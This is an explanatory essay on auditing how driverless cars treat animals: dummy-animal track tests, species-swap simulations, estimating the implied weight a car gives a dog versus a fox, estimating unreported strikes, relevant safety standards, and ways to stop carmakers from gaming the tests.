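Even with perfect reporting, settling the dispute would take a long time. If one fleet hit animals half as often as another, researchers would need about 68 strikes, 45 by one fleet and 23 by the other, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At Waymo's reported strike rate, each fleet would have to drive almost 900 million kilometres, more than three times the distance Waymo's cars had covered by the end of 2025. Auditors therefore have to stage encounters with animals instead of waiting for them.

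### Dummy animals on a test track

An auditor could start by testing a car on a closed track with dummy animals, much as researchers test robotic mowers with dummy hedgehogs. The dummy has to resemble a real animal to every sensor on the car. It needs a realistic coat for the cameras, the right shape for lidar and a realistic radar echo. If the car has a thermal camera, the dummy also needs a heater.

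The tests should recreate situations in which cars have hit animals. A dummy dog could come out from between parked cars, and a dummy cat could sit under a stationary car while a dummy person crouches beside it. In some runs, a soft dummy vehicle should follow the car being tested, because a car that spares every dog by braking dangerously hard should not pass. Other runs should include a plastic bag in the road to measure needless braking.

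Showing that a car is reliable takes many runs. To be 95% confident that it avoids an animal dummy at least 95% of the time, an auditor needs 59 runs without a failure. Testing four species by day and by night, in three situations, with and without a following vehicle, gives 48 combinations and about 2,800 runs. An auditor would probably run the most important combinations on the track and the rest in simulation, using the track results to check that the simulation is realistic.

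### Changing only the species

In simulation, an auditor can replay a scene and change only the animal, for example by replacing a dog with a fox of the same size that follows the same path at the same speed. If the car brakes less often for the fox, the difference must be due to species or appearance.

The auditor should swap one animal for another both in the simulated sensor data, which tests the whole system, and in the label the planner receives, which tests only the planner. Suppose the car brakes for 92% of dogs and 61% of foxes in the first test, but for 94% of dogs and 91% of foxes in the second, where the planner receives the correct label. Most of the gap in the first test then comes from detection, and making the planner give foxes more weight would do little to close it.

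An end-to-end network has no separate label to change, so an auditor can test only the whole system. This would still show whether the system treats dogs and foxes differently, but finding out why would take further tests, such as showing it a fox with a dog's coat.

### Estimating the implied weight

When a car brakes for a dog on an empty street, an auditor learns very little about how much weight the car implicitly gives to harming the dog, because almost any weight above zero would favour braking. The auditor learns more when the choice is close to the scene's break-even weight, at which braking and carrying on are equally good. The auditor can raise that break-even weight by having a van follow the car more closely, which makes braking riskier.

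The auditor then runs each scene many times, slightly varying the light, timing and position, and records how often the car brakes. These results are invented and assume 200 runs for each animal at each level.

| Break-even weight of the scene | Braked for the dog | Braked for the fox |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 98% | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 5% | under 1% |

A simple curve fits these results:

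chance of braking = 1 ÷ (1 + (*b* ÷ *w*)^*s*)

Here *b* is the scene's break-even weight, *w* is the implied weight and *s* is how sharply the car's behaviour changes around *w*. The car brakes half the time when *b* equals *w*. For this car, *s* is 1, and the implied weight is about 0.0005 for the dog and 0.00005 for the fox. With this many runs, the dog's weight could plausibly be from 0.0004 to 0.0006. The dog counts about ten times as much as the fox, with a range of roughly 7 to 14 times.

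The ratio of the two weights is more reliable than either weight alone. If the auditor overestimates the danger from the van threefold, both weights are three times too high, but their ratio is unchanged. Auditors could therefore show that a car favours dogs over foxes long before they could agree on how much it favours people over dogs.

The same method can reveal a limit on how much risk to people the car will accept to avoid hitting an animal. If the car stops braking at the same level of human risk for one dog, ten dogs and a fox, it is probably following a fixed limit, and the weight it gives the animals has no effect near that limit.

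### From a published policy to the fleet on the road

An auditor can compare these results with what the company has promised. A company that promised to treat dogs and foxes alike would fail on the invented figures. Waymo's public remarks about large and small animals are too vague to test this way, because they don't specify what a car should do for a fox when nobody is behind the car. If a company has no policy, the auditor could publish the implied weights and ask whether the company intended them.

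An audit of one software version may not apply to the next. The car that killed KitKat was running version 10 of Waymo's system, and the one that hit a dog in June 2026 was running version 11. The auditor should rerun a fixed set of test scenes after every major update and add new ones the company hasn't seen.

Monitoring on real roads would show whether the test results hold. The company should report strikes and near misses per million kilometres, by species, place and hour. The auditor could estimate how many strikes the company misses by comparing its list with an independent one from vets, animal shelters and residents. Suppose the company lists 40 strikes, the independent list has 30, and 12 appear on both. The company has recorded 12 of the 30 strikes on the independent list, or 40%. If it recorded the same share of all strikes, the true total would be about 100.

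That calculation assumes that a strike on one list is no more likely than other strikes to appear on the second. In practice, both lists will tend to include large dogs and miss toads, so 100 would probably be too low. Inspecting the undersides of a random sample of cars at the depot could help find some of the missed strikes.

### Safety cases that could include animals

Companies could put the results into the safety documents they already prepare. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard doesn't set pass marks, so a company could add its own claim about animals. For example, it could claim that its car avoids at least 95% of dogs above 5 kilograms that are visible for two seconds on a street with a 50 km/h limit. The evidence would come from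 the track tests, simulations and monitoring.

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot pick out a grey cat on dark tarmac. Engineers following the standard search for the conditions that cause such failures and try to reduce the number still undiscovered. This method is well suited to reducing harm to animals. But the standard covers harm to people, so a company could follow it fully and consider a cat only as something that might make the car swerve.

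IEEE 7000 covers an earlier stage, when engineers decide which values to design for. It describes how to consult the people a product affects, rank their values and turn those values into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. Vets and ecologists could speak for animals in that process. However, the standard governs only the process, so two companies could both follow it and choose weights for animal harm that differ by a factor of a thousand.

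An auditor could use IEEE 7000 to document why the company chose its animal weights, ISO 21448 to look for animals the car misses, and UL 4600 to organize the evidence. None of these standards requires a company to publish its weights, so a regulator or a city would have to add that requirement.

### Who could run the audit

NHTSA has the strongest powers to obtain logs, but its legal task is to reduce deaths and injuries from traffic accidents, so it is unlikely to spend much on studying harm to animals such as foxes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) already studies animal crashes and driverless cars. Because insurers pay for damage from deer, it would have a reason to test how cars respond to large animals, but less reason to test how they respond to cats.

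A university or commercial testing laboratory could do the technical work, with vets and ecologists choosing the species and situations. The laboratory should not depend on carmakers for most of its income. Animal-welfare groups could help pay for the testing or press governments to require it. No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* reports that the group has asked for legislation on autonomous vehicles after the Waymo collisions.

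### Cost, secrecy and gaming

If each of the 2,800 track runs cost $300, the audit would cost $840,000, or $210 per car for a fleet of 4,000. A large taxi company could afford that, especially if the same test days also covered pedestrians, but the same bill could ruin a start-up with 20 delivery robots. Those robots move at walking pace and rarely have to weigh an animal's safety against a person's, so a city could learn most of what it needs to know from a few dozen runs with dummy dogs.

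Companies could also object that an audit would expose trade secrets. But track tests don't require access to the software, and an auditor could examine logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. Companies may be more afraid of a headline about how little weight their cars give to a dog. That fear is reasonable, because a company that measures its implied weights could look worse than a rival that never checked. Requiring every company to publish the same measurements would remove that disadvantage.

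The hardest problem is stopping carmakers from gaming the tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and a carmaker could similarly train its software to recognise dummy dogs. Auditors could make this harder by changing the dummies, keeping the test scenes secret and testing cars taken from service without warning. They could also compare test scores with how often the cars hit real animals on the road. If a car avoids 98% of dummy dogs but local vets keep treating dogs hit by the same model, the auditor should stop relying on the dummy tests.

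A company could also improve its figures by making its cars worse at detecting impacts, since it can't report strikes they don't detect. To discourage this, a regulator could judge companies partly on the share of strikes on the independent list that they had already found themselves. A company that found 90% of them would then look better than one that found 10%, even if it reported more strikes.
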